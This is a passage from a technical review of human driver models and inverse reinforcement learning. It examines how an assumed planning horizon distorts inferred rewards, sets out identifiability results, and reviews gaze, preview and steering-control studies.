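Engström's original driver model would react too quickly in an emergency. Schumann and colleagues extended the horizon to 6 seconds (30 steps of 0.2 seconds) and added the looming threshold, evidence accumulation, and an expectation that other drivers will obey the rules. At each step, the model calculates how far the current plan falls short of what the driver would prefer to see and adds this shortfall to a running total. It searches for an entirely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold, and until then it extends the old one.

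In one simulation, a car 1.5 seconds ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence to replan, and 0.2 seconds to move their foot to the brake. The total delay is 1.4 seconds, and none of it depends on how far ahead the driver plans.

The researchers tuned thirteen settings by hand on two situations, one in which the car in front brakes and one in which an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. They compared the model's behavior in the second with a British simulator study of 21 or 22 people in each condition. When the oncoming car cut across sharply or only slightly, most people steered around it, and so did the model. At an angle in between, most people crashed, and the model crashed 82% of the time because it couldn't predict which way the other car would go. When it could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed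 52% of the time. Most short-horizon models leave out the limit on how many plans a driver can compare in an emergency.

They then tested the model, without changing any settings, on a third situation, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at an intersection. The model avoided most crashes when the car started from a standstill but often crashed when the car turned without stopping first. Drivers in a Canadian simulator study, with 26 people in each condition, did the same, and the model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is stronger evidence than anything in the merging study, because the model was not tuned on these drivers' data.

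Schumann and colleagues also removed the model's mechanisms one at a time.

| Removed | What changed |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Much faster reactions in all three situations, and no crashes with the car that turned without stopping |
| Uncertainty about the other car's movements | No crashes with the oncoming car or at the intersection |
| Looming threshold | Braking too early when the car in front was far away |
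| Expectation that others obey the rules | Almost no crashes at the intersection, but excessive caution in ordinary traffic |
| Epistemic value | Almost no change |

Most of the simplified drivers were safer than real people in at least one situation, which made them worse models of real drivers. All of them kept the 6-second horizon, so a long horizon isn't enough to reproduce human reactions, though it may still be necessary. The researchers varied the thirteen hand-tuned settings to see how much each one mattered, but the planning horizon wasn't among them.

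The other car in these tests never reacted to the driver, so the tests don't show that the model can handle a negotiation like the merge. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to two drivers who interact. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model to predict that drivers feel worse when the outlook is poorer than expected and become more alert when a crash seems possible. These predictions agree with patterns reported in similar situations, but the study used only simulations.

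### Rewriting the findings as a planner

Defenders of reward planning can accept nearly all of this and reply that it doesn't require a different kind of model. A receding-horizon planner need not know the true state of the world, so the model can treat looming as noisy perception. It can represent a reluctance to replan as a penalty for changing plans. People who stop at a yellow light may dislike running red lights, and the reward can include that dislike. Someone who values the hundredth point less than the tenth may prefer the stable tower without distorting any probabilities.

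The merging model is close to a reward planner. Its drivers minimize a cost function over 6 seconds, with a limit on risk in place of the collision penalty used in other models. They differ from the drivers in Sadigh's model mainly in what they believe about the other car and when they replan.

For active inference, the translation is almost exact. Schumann and colleagues describe the driver's preferred speed as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and the preferred acceleration as one centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². Pragmatic value is the logarithm of these preferences, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic. Apart from a constant, the two terms come to

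−2(speed − preferred speed)² − 50(acceleration)²

which is an ordinary reward function with weights of 2 and 50. Engström and colleagues say themselves that pragmatic value works much like a reward. Schumann and colleagues concede that without epistemic value, which made almost no difference in their tests, the model would resemble model predictive control with uncertain beliefs.

Drivers can almost always be described as maximizing something, so the dispute isn't really about that. With enough freedom to choose the reward, the beliefs and the noise, a modeler can make a planner match almost any behavior after the fact, and a good fit then reveals little about the driver. For example, if a driver runs into the back of a slowing car without braking, a planner can fit the crash equally well by assuming that the driver cared too little about crashing, failed to see the gap closing, or was slow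 to decide.

The explanations make different predictions. If looming is the problem, the lowest closing speed the driver can detect should be 25 times as high at 100 meters as at 20. Someone who cares little about crashing should brake late at both distances. A planner with a looming term also makes the first prediction, but only if the modeler sets the term in advance and doesn't adjust it to fit each new result. The intersection test met this standard. A reward planner with the same perceptual limits could be tested the same way, but until one is, the reply shows only that such a planner could be built.

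The critics' models also have many adjustable settings. Schumann and colleagues tuned thirteen by hand, and Siebinga and colleagues chose values for ten and then fitted two thresholds to each driver. Those thresholds are hard to estimate because a driver's behavior shows only that the risk was above the threshold when they acted and below it when they didn't.

The choice of explanation affects how a car that learns rewards from behavior will treat other drivers. If a driver brakes late because they couldn't see the gap closing, IRL that assumes accurate perception will infer that they don't much mind being close to other cars. The automated car may then cut in 20 meters ahead of the driver, who can see the gap closing at that distance and may mind.

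## What a wrong horizon does to the inferred reward

A wrong guess about how far ahead a driver looks distorts the inferred reward, much as a wrong guess about what the driver can see does. The driver behind the truck loses H by staying and 2 + c by overtaking, where c is the penalty for effort and risk, so the driver overtakes if c is less than H − 2. An analyst who watches the driver overtake learns only that c is less than H − 2, and has to find H some other way.

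Two drivers behind a truck dislike overtaking equally, with c = 3 for both. The first looks 10 seconds ahead and overtakes. An analyst who assumes a horizon of 3 seconds concludes that this driver's c is below 1 and that the driver is reckless. The second looks only 3 seconds ahead and stays behind the truck. An analyst who assumes a horizon of 10 seconds concludes that this driver's c is above 8 and that the driver is timid.

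Each analyst's model reproduces the behavior it was inferred from, so the mistake shows up only when the situation changes. Suppose the first analyst settles on c = 0.5. On a road where overtaking takes 4 seconds, the first driver still overtakes, losing 7 units instead of the 10 lost by staying. The analyst's model predicts that the driver will stay, because the benefit of overtaking comes after the model's 3-second window. Suppose the second analyst settles on c = 9, and the second driver meets a slower truck that costs 2 units a second. The driver still stays, losing 6 units instead of the 7 lost by overtaking. The analyst's model predicts overtaking, with a loss of 13 units instead of 20.

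The error can also end up in a different part of the reward. If the first analyst already knows that c = 3 and estimates the loss per second instead, a 3-second horizon implies a loss of more than 3 units a second. The driver then seems to strongly dislike trucks, because the short window leaves out most of what they gain by overtaking. Similarly, a driver may move close to another car to reach an open lane several seconds later. A half-second window includes the closeness but not the open lane, which is one possible reason for the low collision weights that researchers have learned from real lane changes.

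### Separating the horizon from the preference

Real drivers are inconsistent, which gives the analyst more to work with, because how often a driver overtakes is more informative than a single choice. Let s be the loss per second behind the truck, d the number of seconds that overtaking takes, and b the rationality parameter. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds of overtaking (the logarithm of the probability of overtaking divided by the probability of staying) are

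b[s(H − d) − c]

as long as the horizon is at least d.

Watching one situation many times gives the analyst a good estimate of this number, but nothing else. Take a driver with b = 0.5, H = 6 and c = 3, in a situation where s = 1 and d = 2. The log-odds are 0.5, so the driver overtakes 62% of the time. A driver with the same b but H = 10 and c = 7 would overtake just as often, as would one with the same b and H = 3 who doesn't mind overtaking (c = 0), or a much noisier driver with b = 0.1, H = 10 and c = 3.

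Watching the same driver behind trucks of different speeds provides data at several values of s, but this isn't enough either. The log-odds lie on a straight line in s with slope b(H − d) and intercept −bc, which gives two equations for three unknowns, H, b and c. The analyst can therefore assume almost any horizon and compensate by adjusting b and c. The table shows the result for the same driver, whose true horizon is 6 seconds.

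| Assumed horizon | Inferred b | Inferred c | Predicted overtaking if d = 4 and s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 6 seconds | 0.5 | 3 | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 0.25 | 6 | 50% |

All three versions fit the driver perfectly at every value of s, as long as overtaking takes 2 seconds. The inferred c is the true c multiplied by (assumed horizon − 2)/(true horizon − 2), and more data of the same kind would never correct the error.

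The last column shows that the three versions' predictions differ when overtaking takes longer, so the analyst needs to vary d as well as s. Lengthening the maneuver from 2 to 4 seconds lowers the driver's log-odds from 0.5 to −0.5. This drop of 1 equals 2b in the formula, so b is 0.5. Doubling s while d stays at 2 raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 2.5. This rise of 2 equals b(H − 2), so H is 6. Putting both values into the original situation gives c = 3.

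The estimates are rough unless there is a lot of data. With 100 encounters in each of the three situations, the standard error of b would be about 0.15. An error of that size would move the estimated horizon from 6 seconds to about 5.1 or 7.6.

A harder problem is that c may not stay the same. A longer maneuver is probably riskier, so c may rise with d, but one more situation would be enough to estimate that effect. If c rises with s instead, the problem has no such fix. Suppose pulling out from behind a slower truck feels more dangerous, so that c = c₀ + as. The log-odds become

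b[s(H − a − d) − c₀]

and the driver behaves exactly as if their horizon were a seconds shorter. A driver who looks 10 seconds ahead, with a = 4, is indistinguishable from one who looks 6 seconds ahead. Varied data separate the horizon from the preference only if the analyst has the right formula for the preference.

### What a second horizon reveals

The same difficulty arises for rewards in general. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a demonstrator's behavior when the observer knows the discount factor. The demonstrator in their model earns a bonus for varying its actions. This leads to the same exponential formula as noisy rationality, applied at each step to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

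Even if the observer knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, many rewards fit. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k unknown numbers. The behavior supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, and Cao and colleagues show that this number is the value of being in that state. Whatever values the observer chooses, some reward fits both them and the behavior. For example, a driver who rarely overtakes trucks may dislike overtaking or may see little value in being past the truck.

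Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from behavior under two different discount factors, provided the reward is the same and the observer knows both discount factors. The observer can also recover it from behavior in two sufficiently different environments.

A version of the truck example shows why a second discount factor helps. Each second, the driver either stays and loses s, or overtakes and loses p in total and nothing after that. Let s = 1, p = 5 and b = 1. A driver with γ = 0.9 per second (an effective horizon of 10 seconds) has a 44% chance of overtaking in any given second, compared with 4.5% for a driver with γ = 0.5 (an effective horizon of 2 seconds).

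An observer who sees only the farsighted driver can't distinguish between rewards on the line p = 10s − 5. For an observer who sees only the shortsighted driver, the indistinguishable rewards are those on the line p = 2s + 3. The slope of each line is that driver's effective horizon in seconds. The lines cross only at s = 1 and p = 5, so an observer who sees both drivers can recover the reward.

But the observer has to know both discount factors. If they assume 0.8 for the farsighted driver, the first line becomes p = 5s − 2.1, and it crosses the second at s = 1.7 and p = 6.4. The observer still gets a single answer, and it reproduces both drivers' behavior exactly even though it is wrong.

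This result is hard to apply directly to traffic because it requires two known discount factors, and nobody knows a human driver's discount factor. Using different environments is more practical, since the same driver meets many trucks on many roads, but Cao and colleagues treat the discount factor as known in that case too.

### Several experts with one reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the discount factors are known. They consider several experts who share a reward but look different distances ahead, and they try to infer the reward and each expert's discount factor together.

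Adding more drivers wouldn't help in the truck example, because each driver adds one observed probability and one unknown discount factor. In a world with many states, each expert adds many observed choices but still only one unknown, so a wrong set of discount factors is likely to conflict with the data.

Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated worlds, each with three experts. In one, the experts chose between a small reward nearby and a large one farther away. In another, they weighed a large reward against the risk of falling off a cliff. In the third, a "toy" world, they traded the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. The researchers tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, about a million in all, and found that in all three worlds, only with the true combination could any reward reproduce the experts' behavior.

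With only two experts in the toy world, every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted the experts' behavior perfectly, just as a wrong pair fitted the two truck drivers' behavior. About 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks, with errors above 0.5. By comparison, the rewards that Yao and colleagues learned from three experts had average errors of 0.04 or less in five of six tests and 0.21 in the sixth.

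Trying a million combinations is slow, so they developed two algorithms that use the results of earlier guesses to choose which discount factors to try next. They also had to change the standard methods, because a simple extension of one could give two experts the same discount factor even when the experts behaved differently. Their replacement looks for a reward that makes each expert's choices better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin in the states where the experts can be told apart. In the toy world, this method inferred discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These were in the right order but didn't match the true values, so they show which experts looked farther ahead but not how far.

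The claim that observing enough experts reveals both the reward and the discount factors has limited support. The evidence is three small worlds and an argument from counting equations, and Yao and colleagues don't prove how many experts are enough. Their exhaustive search also used the experts' exact choice probabilities. An observer with limited data has to accept approximate matches, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm then allows more solutions than the theory suggests.

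The assumption of a shared reward is an even bigger problem for drivers, because it would mean that an aggressive driver and a cautious one want the same things and differ only in how far ahead they look. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case in which both rewards and horizons differ. Until someone solves it, comparing one driver's choices across different situations looks more promising than pooling choices from different drivers.

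### Between copying and planning

The horizon also determines how much IRL differs from simple imitation. If the learner looks only one step ahead, the reward only has to rank the actions available now. The learner can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the demonstrator did and 0 to everything else, which amounts to copying and gives no guidance in states the demonstrator never visited. With a longer horizon, a single reward at a destination can explain choices in hundreds of states and predict what the demonstrator would do in new ones.

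*Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) varies the horizon to move between the extremes of imitation and full IRL. Its method relies on handcrafted reward features and, as Xu, Gao and Hsu point out, is limited to small tasks with discrete states.

Receding-horizon IRL, which Xu, Gao and Hsu tested on a hopping robot, extends the idea to continuous movement. The learner starts from a guess at the cost function and samples many random sequences of K control commands from the current state. A simulator predicts where each sequence leads, and the learner gives lower-cost sequences exponentially more weight. It then compares the weighted samples with the next K steps of the demonstrations, lowering the cost of states the demonstrator visited and raising the cost of states the weighted samples visited. The learner carries out the first command of its averaged plan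 and repeats the process from the new state.

Matching short pieces could let small errors build up over a long task. Xu, Gao and Hsu prove that if every piece matches closely enough, the limit on the total error grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas in standard imitation it can grow with the square of the length.

Xu, Gao and Hsu compared their method with three others on six simulated tasks, using demonstrations from trained programs. Without noise in the controls, it did about as well on most tasks as f-IRL, a leading method that matches behavior over the whole task. With heavy noise, it reached 96% of the demonstrator's score on the hopping robot, against 43% for f-IRL. On a car-racing task that used raw images, it reached 40% without noise, against 9% for f-IRL. It learned to take sharp turns but not to drive fast enough. They attribute the advantage under noise to the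 way their method models the noise, so it isn't evidence for a short horizon.

#### A reward that works only with its planner

These scores measure how well the learned behavior does under the true reward, not whether the learned cost function is right. Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that optimizing over short pieces may tie the learned cost to the planner that produced it, and they leave open whether it would work with a different planner.

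In the truck example, an analyst who assumes a 3-second horizon could explain the farsighted driver by a loss of 3.5 units a second instead of 1. With this reward, the analyst would correctly predict that the driver overtakes when c = 3. But a planner that used the same reward with a 10-second horizon would overtake for any c below 28, whereas the real driver would do so only for c below 8. Correcting the horizon without relearning the reward would therefore make the predictions worse.

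Xu, Gao and Hsu tested whether costs learned without noise still worked when a new controller ran under heavy noise. The new controller reached 67% of the demonstrator's noise-free score on the hopping robot, but only 15% on a four-legged robot. For f-IRL, the figures were 62% and 8%. These tests changed the noise rather than the horizon, so they don't settle how a wrong horizon affects the inferred reward.

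Adding a terminal value is one way to use a learned reward with a short window. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, keep three things from training: a reward, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and an estimate of long-term value, which serves as the terminal value. The policy suggests actions, and the planner scores them. The best windows were 10 to 50 steps. On a simulated hopping robot, this planner scored 3,633, compared with 3,506 for the policy alone and 3,570 for the demonstrator. A planner that used the learned reward with random actions in place of the policy scored 319. This shows that a learned reward can be of little use without the rest of the system that produced it. It doesn't prove that the reward was bad, since planning with random actions might also do badly with the true one.

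### When the wrong horizon predicts better

A horizon that is too short can still improve predictions. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, whose work on overfitting supplied one of the reasons for assuming a short horizon, state their main result in terms of discount factors. It is easier to follow in terms of effective horizons. Let X = 1/(1 − γ₀) be the demonstrator's effective horizon in steps and x = 1/(1 − γ) the learner's, with x no longer than X. R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the reward lost by following the learned behavior instead of the demonstrator's is at most

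R_max × [2x²ε + (X − x)]

where

ε = √(log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N).

Here N is the number of demonstrated choices, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of behaviors that could be optimal at the learner's horizon.

The term 2x²ε comes from scarce data. It grows with the square of the learner's horizon because an error in the inferred reward affects every step the learner adds up. The term X − x comes from the shorter horizon. If |Π| didn't depend on the horizon, the total would be smallest at x = 1/(4ε), or at X if that is shorter. Since ε is proportional to 1/√N, four times as much data would double the best horizon.

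The number of possible behaviors, |Π|, grows with the horizon, which favors short horizons even more. With γ close to 1, a world built for the proof, with 100 states and 9 actions, would have more than 10⁹¹ possible behaviors. The proof that only one behavior is possible at γ = 0 assumes that the learner already knows which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. Behind the truck, that action is staying, so a learner with γ = 0 can never predict overtaking.

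Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu also prove that, under the same conditions, any behavior that is optimal at one horizon is optimal at every longer horizon for some other reward. An observer who assumes too long a horizon can therefore always find a reward that fits, as the analyst who saw timidity did. This means that even an observer who knows everything a person would do in one environment can't prove that the person is shortsighted.

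#### How much the bound is worth

The bound is too loose to help choose a horizon. If the demonstrator's γ is 0.99, X is 100 steps, and no behavior can lose more than 100 R_max. For a learner with γ = 0.9, x is 10, so the second term alone is 90 R_max. With 100 states, 100 demonstrated choices and δ = 0.05, the first term adds at least 37 R_max, which brings the total to at least 127 R_max, more than the largest possible loss. A learner using the true γ of 0.99 would need about 138,000 demonstrated choices to bring the bound below 100 R_max, even with one candidate behavior.

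The proof also has a gap. The derivation in the appendix gives a factor of √(N/2), but the theorem has √(1/2N). With the appendix's factor, the bound on the error would grow as data accumulated. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu call this counterintuitive and argue that large errors still become less likely, but their argument doesn't lead to the theorem's formula.

Even if the formula is right, it applies to the most accurate of the rewards that fit the data. A real algorithm picks one of these rewards by its own rule, and may pick a less accurate one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu raise this point themselves and test two algorithms with different rules. These experiments are better evidence that a shorter horizon can help than the theorem is.

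#### Four simulated tasks

Both algorithms learned from demonstrators moving around a grid. In each square, the demonstrators chose one of nine actions but had a 10% chance of moving at random instead.

| Task | Squares | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 100 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 225 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on its color |
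| Objectworld-nonlinear | 100 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the colors of nearby objects |

The researchers created ten random versions of each task and counted the squares where the learned behavior differed from the demonstrator's. One algorithm used discount factors, and the demonstrator's was 0.99 (100 steps). The other used a fixed window, and the demonstrator's was 20 steps. These grid steps have no duration in seconds.

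Both algorithms did best with a horizon shorter than the demonstrator's. When data were limited, errors generally fell at first as the horizon grew, then rose sharply.

As data accumulated, the best horizon shortened before it lengthened, although the bound implies that it should only lengthen. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu explain that the best horizon is long at first because the learner must guess what the demonstrator would do in squares missing from the data, which it can do only by working out where the demonstrator is heading. With somewhat more data, avoiding overfitting becomes more important, so the best horizon shortens.

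With plenty of data, the first algorithm made few errors even at very short horizons, because the data included the demonstrator's choice in most squares and the algorithm could copy it. The second couldn't, because its reward was a weighted sum of features, which wasn't flexible enough to match every choice. Most driver models also use weighted sums, so they probably can't avoid errors by copying either.

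Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu recommend learning the reward and the horizon together. They try 20 discount factors, learn a reward for each from 80% of the demonstrations, and keep the one that best predicts the other 20%. This cross-validation did almost as well as choosing the discount factor with full knowledge of the demonstrator's behavior, and better than using the true discount factor.

But in these tests the demonstrator's horizon was longer than the one chosen this way, so the chosen horizon shouldn't be taken as an estimate of it. If a 1-second horizon predicted best in cross-validation on recorded driving, the drivers might really look 1 second ahead, or there might be too few recordings to support a longer horizon. Adding recordings would help tell these apart, since the best horizon should eventually lengthen if lack of data was the reason.

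The experiments and the theorem also leave out the case that matters most for human drivers, in which the learner looks farther ahead than a shortsighted driver. Every demonstrator was an optimal planner with a longer horizon than the learner's. The tests counted matching actions rather than comparing the inferred reward with the true one. By that measure, the analysts who saw a reckless driver and a timid one would have made no errors on the choices they observed.

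## How far ahead drivers and collaborators look

The horizon that predicts best in cross-validation can be shorter than the driver's own, so it would be better to measure how far ahead people look without fitting a reward. But looking ahead can mean several things. A driver approaching a bend at 20 m/s may be looking at a point 40 meters away, which the car will reach in 2 seconds, while their steering may depend only on the next second of road. They may also be counting on someone in the next lane to let them in 5 seconds from now. Most reward models use a single horizon for both steering and negotiating with other drivers.

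### Where drivers look

Researchers who track drivers' eyes usually express distances as time headways, meaning the time the car will take to reach a point at its current speed. According to Lappi's *Gaze Strategies in Driving* (2022), drivers mostly look at the road 1 to 2 seconds ahead. Lappi calls these glances guiding fixations because they are closely tied to steering. Between these glances, drivers look farther up the road, at the road less than a second ahead, and at mirrors and instruments.

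*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* distinguishes guiding fixations from glances at the start of an upcoming bend. In manual driving, guiding fixations averaged 1.91 seconds ahead of the car and glances at the bend averaged 3.32 seconds. The second figure depends partly on where the bend was, so it isn't a limit on how far ahead people can look. When the car steered itself, the averages rose by about 0.15 and 0.28 seconds, respectively. Drivers had no steering to plan in that condition, so we can't infer how far ahead they plan from gaze distance alone.

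Drivers also turn their eyes about a second before the car turns. Lappi stresses that this lead time is different from headway. If a driver at 20 m/s looks at a point 40 meters ahead, the headway is 2 seconds. If the car begins to turn a second later, the point is by then only 1 second away. The eyes can therefore be 2 seconds ahead while the steering deals with much closer road.

People can also plan for something before looking directly at it. *Coordination of gaze and action during high-speed steering and obstacle avoidance* describes an earlier experiment in which people steered through a series of slalom gates. They usually watched the nearest gate until it was about 1.5 seconds away, then looked at the next one. In *Prospective control of steering through multiple waypoints*, people adjusted their approach to one gate to suit the position of the next gate, sometimes before looking directly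 at it.

### How much of the road steering uses

A more direct test is to hide the road beyond a certain point and see whether people steer worse. Van der El, Padmos and colleagues (2018) ran a simpler version of this test in *Effects of Preview Time in Manual Tracking Tasks*. Eight people used a small joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, while the display showed between 0 and 2 seconds of the target's future path.

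When the joystick set the marker's speed, the eight participants did better the farther ahead they could see, up to about 0.6 seconds. When it set the marker's acceleration, the same people improved up to about 1.15 seconds. The second version is harder because the marker keeps moving after the joystick returns to the center. Preview beyond these limits didn't change how people steered or how well they did. The useful amount of preview therefore depends on what a person is controlling. Earlier studies of tracking and driving found that more preview stops helping somewhere between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds.

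In *A Unifying Theory of Driver Perception and Steering Control*, van der El, Pool and colleagues (2019) asked eight people to follow a centerline at 50 km/h in a simulator while simulated gusts pushed the car sideways and turned it. The researchers built the bends and the two kinds of gust from different frequencies, so they could tell from the steering which of the three a driver was responding to.

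Drivers behaved as if they were steering to reduce the angle between the car's heading and an aim point on the road. For small angles,

angle ≈ (sideways distance to the aim point) / (speed × T) − heading

where T is how many seconds ahead the aim point lies. A nearer aim point makes the car's sideways position matter more relative to its heading. If the car is half a meter off the center of a straight road and parallel to it, the angle is 3.4° with an aim point 0.6 seconds ahead and 6.9° with one 0.3 seconds ahead.

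On winding roads, the researchers estimated T in two ways, from how drivers weighed position against heading and from how early they responded to bends. The two estimates agreed for all eight drivers, at 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. On straight roads, only the first method works, and it gave 0.25 to 0.55 seconds. The farthest part of the road that affected steering was about 0.9 seconds ahead. Land and Horwood had found almost the same value, 0.93 seconds, by hiding parts of the road from drivers.

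Van der El and colleagues then varied T in simulations of the fitted model. The car became unstable when the aim point was less than about 0.3 seconds ahead, and generally strayed farther from the centerline when it was more than 0.5 to 1 second ahead. So drivers may look less than a second ahead in this task because looking farther doesn't help them. They saw only a centerline, drove at a fixed speed without traffic, and had no reason to plan for anything several seconds away.

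### Drivers as optimal planners

A driver can steer toward an aim point without adding up reward, but engineers have also modeled steering as planning since around 1980, when Charles MacAdam developed optimal preview control. The driver in his model predicts the car's path over a preview window, chooses the steering angle that would keep the car closest to the desired path if held throughout the window, and then repeats the calculation. This is receding-horizon planning with a penalty for leaving the path.

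Suppose a car is parallel to a straight path but 1 meter to one side, and the driver chooses a constant sideways acceleration a toward the path. After t seconds, the car is 1 − at²/2 meters from the path. If the driver minimizes the squared distance integrated over the next T seconds, then a = 10/(3T²). A driver who looks 1 second ahead therefore chooses 3.3 m/s², and one who looks 2 seconds ahead chooses 0.83 m/s².

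An analyst who observes 0.83 m/s² can't tell from that value alone whether the driver looks 2 seconds ahead, or looks 1 second ahead and dislikes hard steering enough to add a penalty of 0.15a². The same ambiguity arose with the driver behind the truck, where the alternative explanation was a dislike of overtaking.

The two drivers respond differently when the car is on the path but drifting away at 1 m/s. The driver with the 2-second window chooses 1.25 m/s², and the one who looks 1 second ahead and dislikes steering chooses 0.63 m/s². The penalty on steering reduces a driver's responses to an offset and to a drift by the same factor, so the ratio of the offset response to the drift response is 4/(3T), which depends only on the window length T. An analyst who measures both responses can therefore calculate T.

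This works only if the analyst has the right model. For a driver who steers toward an aim point, the ratio is 1/T, so an aim point 0.6 seconds ahead gives the same ratio as a 0.8-second window. A planner with an infinite horizon that can vary its steering freely also gives that ratio if it puts a weight of about 0.03 on squared acceleration. The same measured ratio could therefore mean that the driver looks 0.6 seconds ahead, 0.8 seconds ahead or indefinitely far ahead. *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (2023) points out that very different control strategies can produce similar behavior.

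#### Fitting planners to real steering

Nash and Cole (2019), in *Identification and validation of a driver steering control model*, use an unlimited horizon. Their driver sees the path only up to a preview time T_p but minimizes

J = Σ (path error² + q × steering²)

where the sum runs over all future steps and q is the cost of steering. Beyond T_p, the driver knows only how such paths tend to vary. The preview time and the planning horizon are therefore separate quantities, although many models treat them as one.

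Five people drove a moving simulator at 10 and 40 m/s. The researchers fitted eleven parameters of a driver model, including the preview time, the driver's delays and the noise in the driver's senses. When fitted to each trial separately, the model explained 98% of the variation in the part of the steering that a linear model can capture. It explained 93% with one set of values for all trials.

Nash and Cole assumed an unlimited planning horizon, so the model's good fit doesn't show that drivers plan without limit. Some assumptions about preview had little effect on the fit, including the unlikely one that drivers see the far end of the visible path as accurately as the near end. Drivers sometimes steered earlier than expected, and Nash and Cole added a time shift to account for this. They suggest that these drivers were lining up some part of the car other than its center of mass with the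 path.

In *Bias-Free Identification of a Linear Model-Predictive Steering Controller* (2012), Keen and Cole fitted a predictive controller to 14 people making double lane changes in a real car. A driver's steering moves the car, and the car's movement affects what the driver does next. Ordinary fitting methods can confuse these two effects and give biased results, so Keen and Cole filtered the prediction errors. The fitted model predicted steering closely and could be used to distinguish the drivers' strategies. In *Identification of the steering control behaviour of five test subjects* (2014), Odhams and Cole found that leaving a driver's time delay and noise out of the model biases the estimates of its other settings.

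These studies show that a predictive controller can reproduce steering well, but a close fit doesn't measure the planning horizon. An experimenter can measure preview time by hiding the road or varying the bends, because drivers can't respond to a bend they don't know about. The planning horizon is harder to measure because a change in the model's steering penalty can offset a change in the horizon.

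### Steering in separate adjustments

Drivers may update their steering less regularly than a receding-horizon model, which usually replans at every step. In the recordings analyzed in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2017), steering looked like a series of separate adjustments. The size of each adjustment depended on the difference between the driver's actual error and the error the driver should have expected. Suppose a driver steers to correct a 1-meter error and expects to be 0.6 meters off half a second later. If the car is 0.6 meters off at that point, the driver doesn't need another correction, even though the car is still off the path.

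Johns and Cole (2015), in *Measurement and mathematical model of a driver's intermittent compensatory steering control*, repeatedly hid the display while people drove a simulator. The model that matched their steering was "serial-ballistic", meaning that the driver plans a movement, carries it out without correcting it, and then plans the next. Johns and Cole built it using the mathematics of model predictive control, so intermittent steering is compatible with planning, but it is evidence against the assumption that drivers replan every tenth of a second.

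### Anticipating other drivers

None of these steering experiments can show how far ahead people anticipate each other's reactions, because the road doesn't react to the driver. The merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because at least some drivers had already changed speed about 4 seconds before the merge point, well beyond a half-second window.

But slowing down for a predicted collision is different from expecting the other driver to react. An experiment could separate the two by telling people in some trials that the other vehicle can't respond. If they then behaved differently 4 seconds before the merge point, they must normally take the other driver's reactions into account that early.

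Gap acceptance has the same problem, because the shortest gap a driver accepts doesn't measure how far ahead they anticipate reactions. Someone who needs 5 seconds to turn across traffic has to judge whether an oncoming car will arrive sooner than that. They can judge this from how fast the car is approaching, without planning 5 seconds of steering or considering whether its driver will slow down.

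The start of preparation is also a poor measure of how far ahead drivers look, as lane changes show. Lappi includes the mirror glance before a lane change among the glances that precede an action by about a second. But that glance may be only a final check, because a driver who wants to leave the highway may have decided a minute earlier to change lanes, without considering how anyone in the next lane would respond. Preparation shows how long the driver has had the maneuver in mind, which may be much longer than they have been predicting the traffic around it.

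Fisac and colleagues note that most receding-horizon planners for cars look about 1 second ahead. Their game uses a horizon of 5 seconds and Sadigh uses half a second, and neither figure is based on measurements of drivers. The merging experiment is a reason to prefer a horizon of several seconds for negotiations, but it can't show whether 5 seconds is better than 4 or 6.

### Reaching and handovers

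According to Lappi, people's eyes also lead their hands by about a second in many everyday tasks, and people glance at objects they will need later. Someone taking a mug may already have looked at the shelf where it will go, but we can't infer from this whether they choose their grasp with the shelf in mind.

In psychologists' experiments on "end-state comfort", people often pick up an object with an awkward grip if it lets them finish the movement comfortably. This shows that people can plan at least one action ahead, so the myopic grasp choice in Dragan's model doesn't seem to hold as a general rule. The model could still work when someone doesn't yet know what they will do with the object, or when the robot hands it over in an unfamiliar way.

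The reaching model of Mainprice and colleagues stops when the hand arrives at its target, so its accuracy can't show whether people were also planning their next action. For both reaching and handovers, counting how many actions ahead people plan would be more useful than measuring a horizon in seconds.

### Speed, workload and experience

If people look a fixed time ahead, the distance they look ahead should increase with speed. In *Cycling around a Curve*, 1 to 2 seconds ahead corresponded to 2.2 to 4.5 meters at the lowest speed and 5.3 to 10.6 meters at the highest. Cyclists did look less at the nearest 3 to 4 meters when they rode faster. But slow bicycles are harder to balance, which could also have drawn their eyes closer at low speeds. The researchers also couldn't calculate exactly how far ahead the cyclists looked.

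Drivers also choose their speed. Lappi explains that they slow down on twisting or cluttered roads, which limits how much they have to process each second. A roughly constant lookahead time may therefore result partly from this choice, and may not hold when a car or an experimenter sets the speed.

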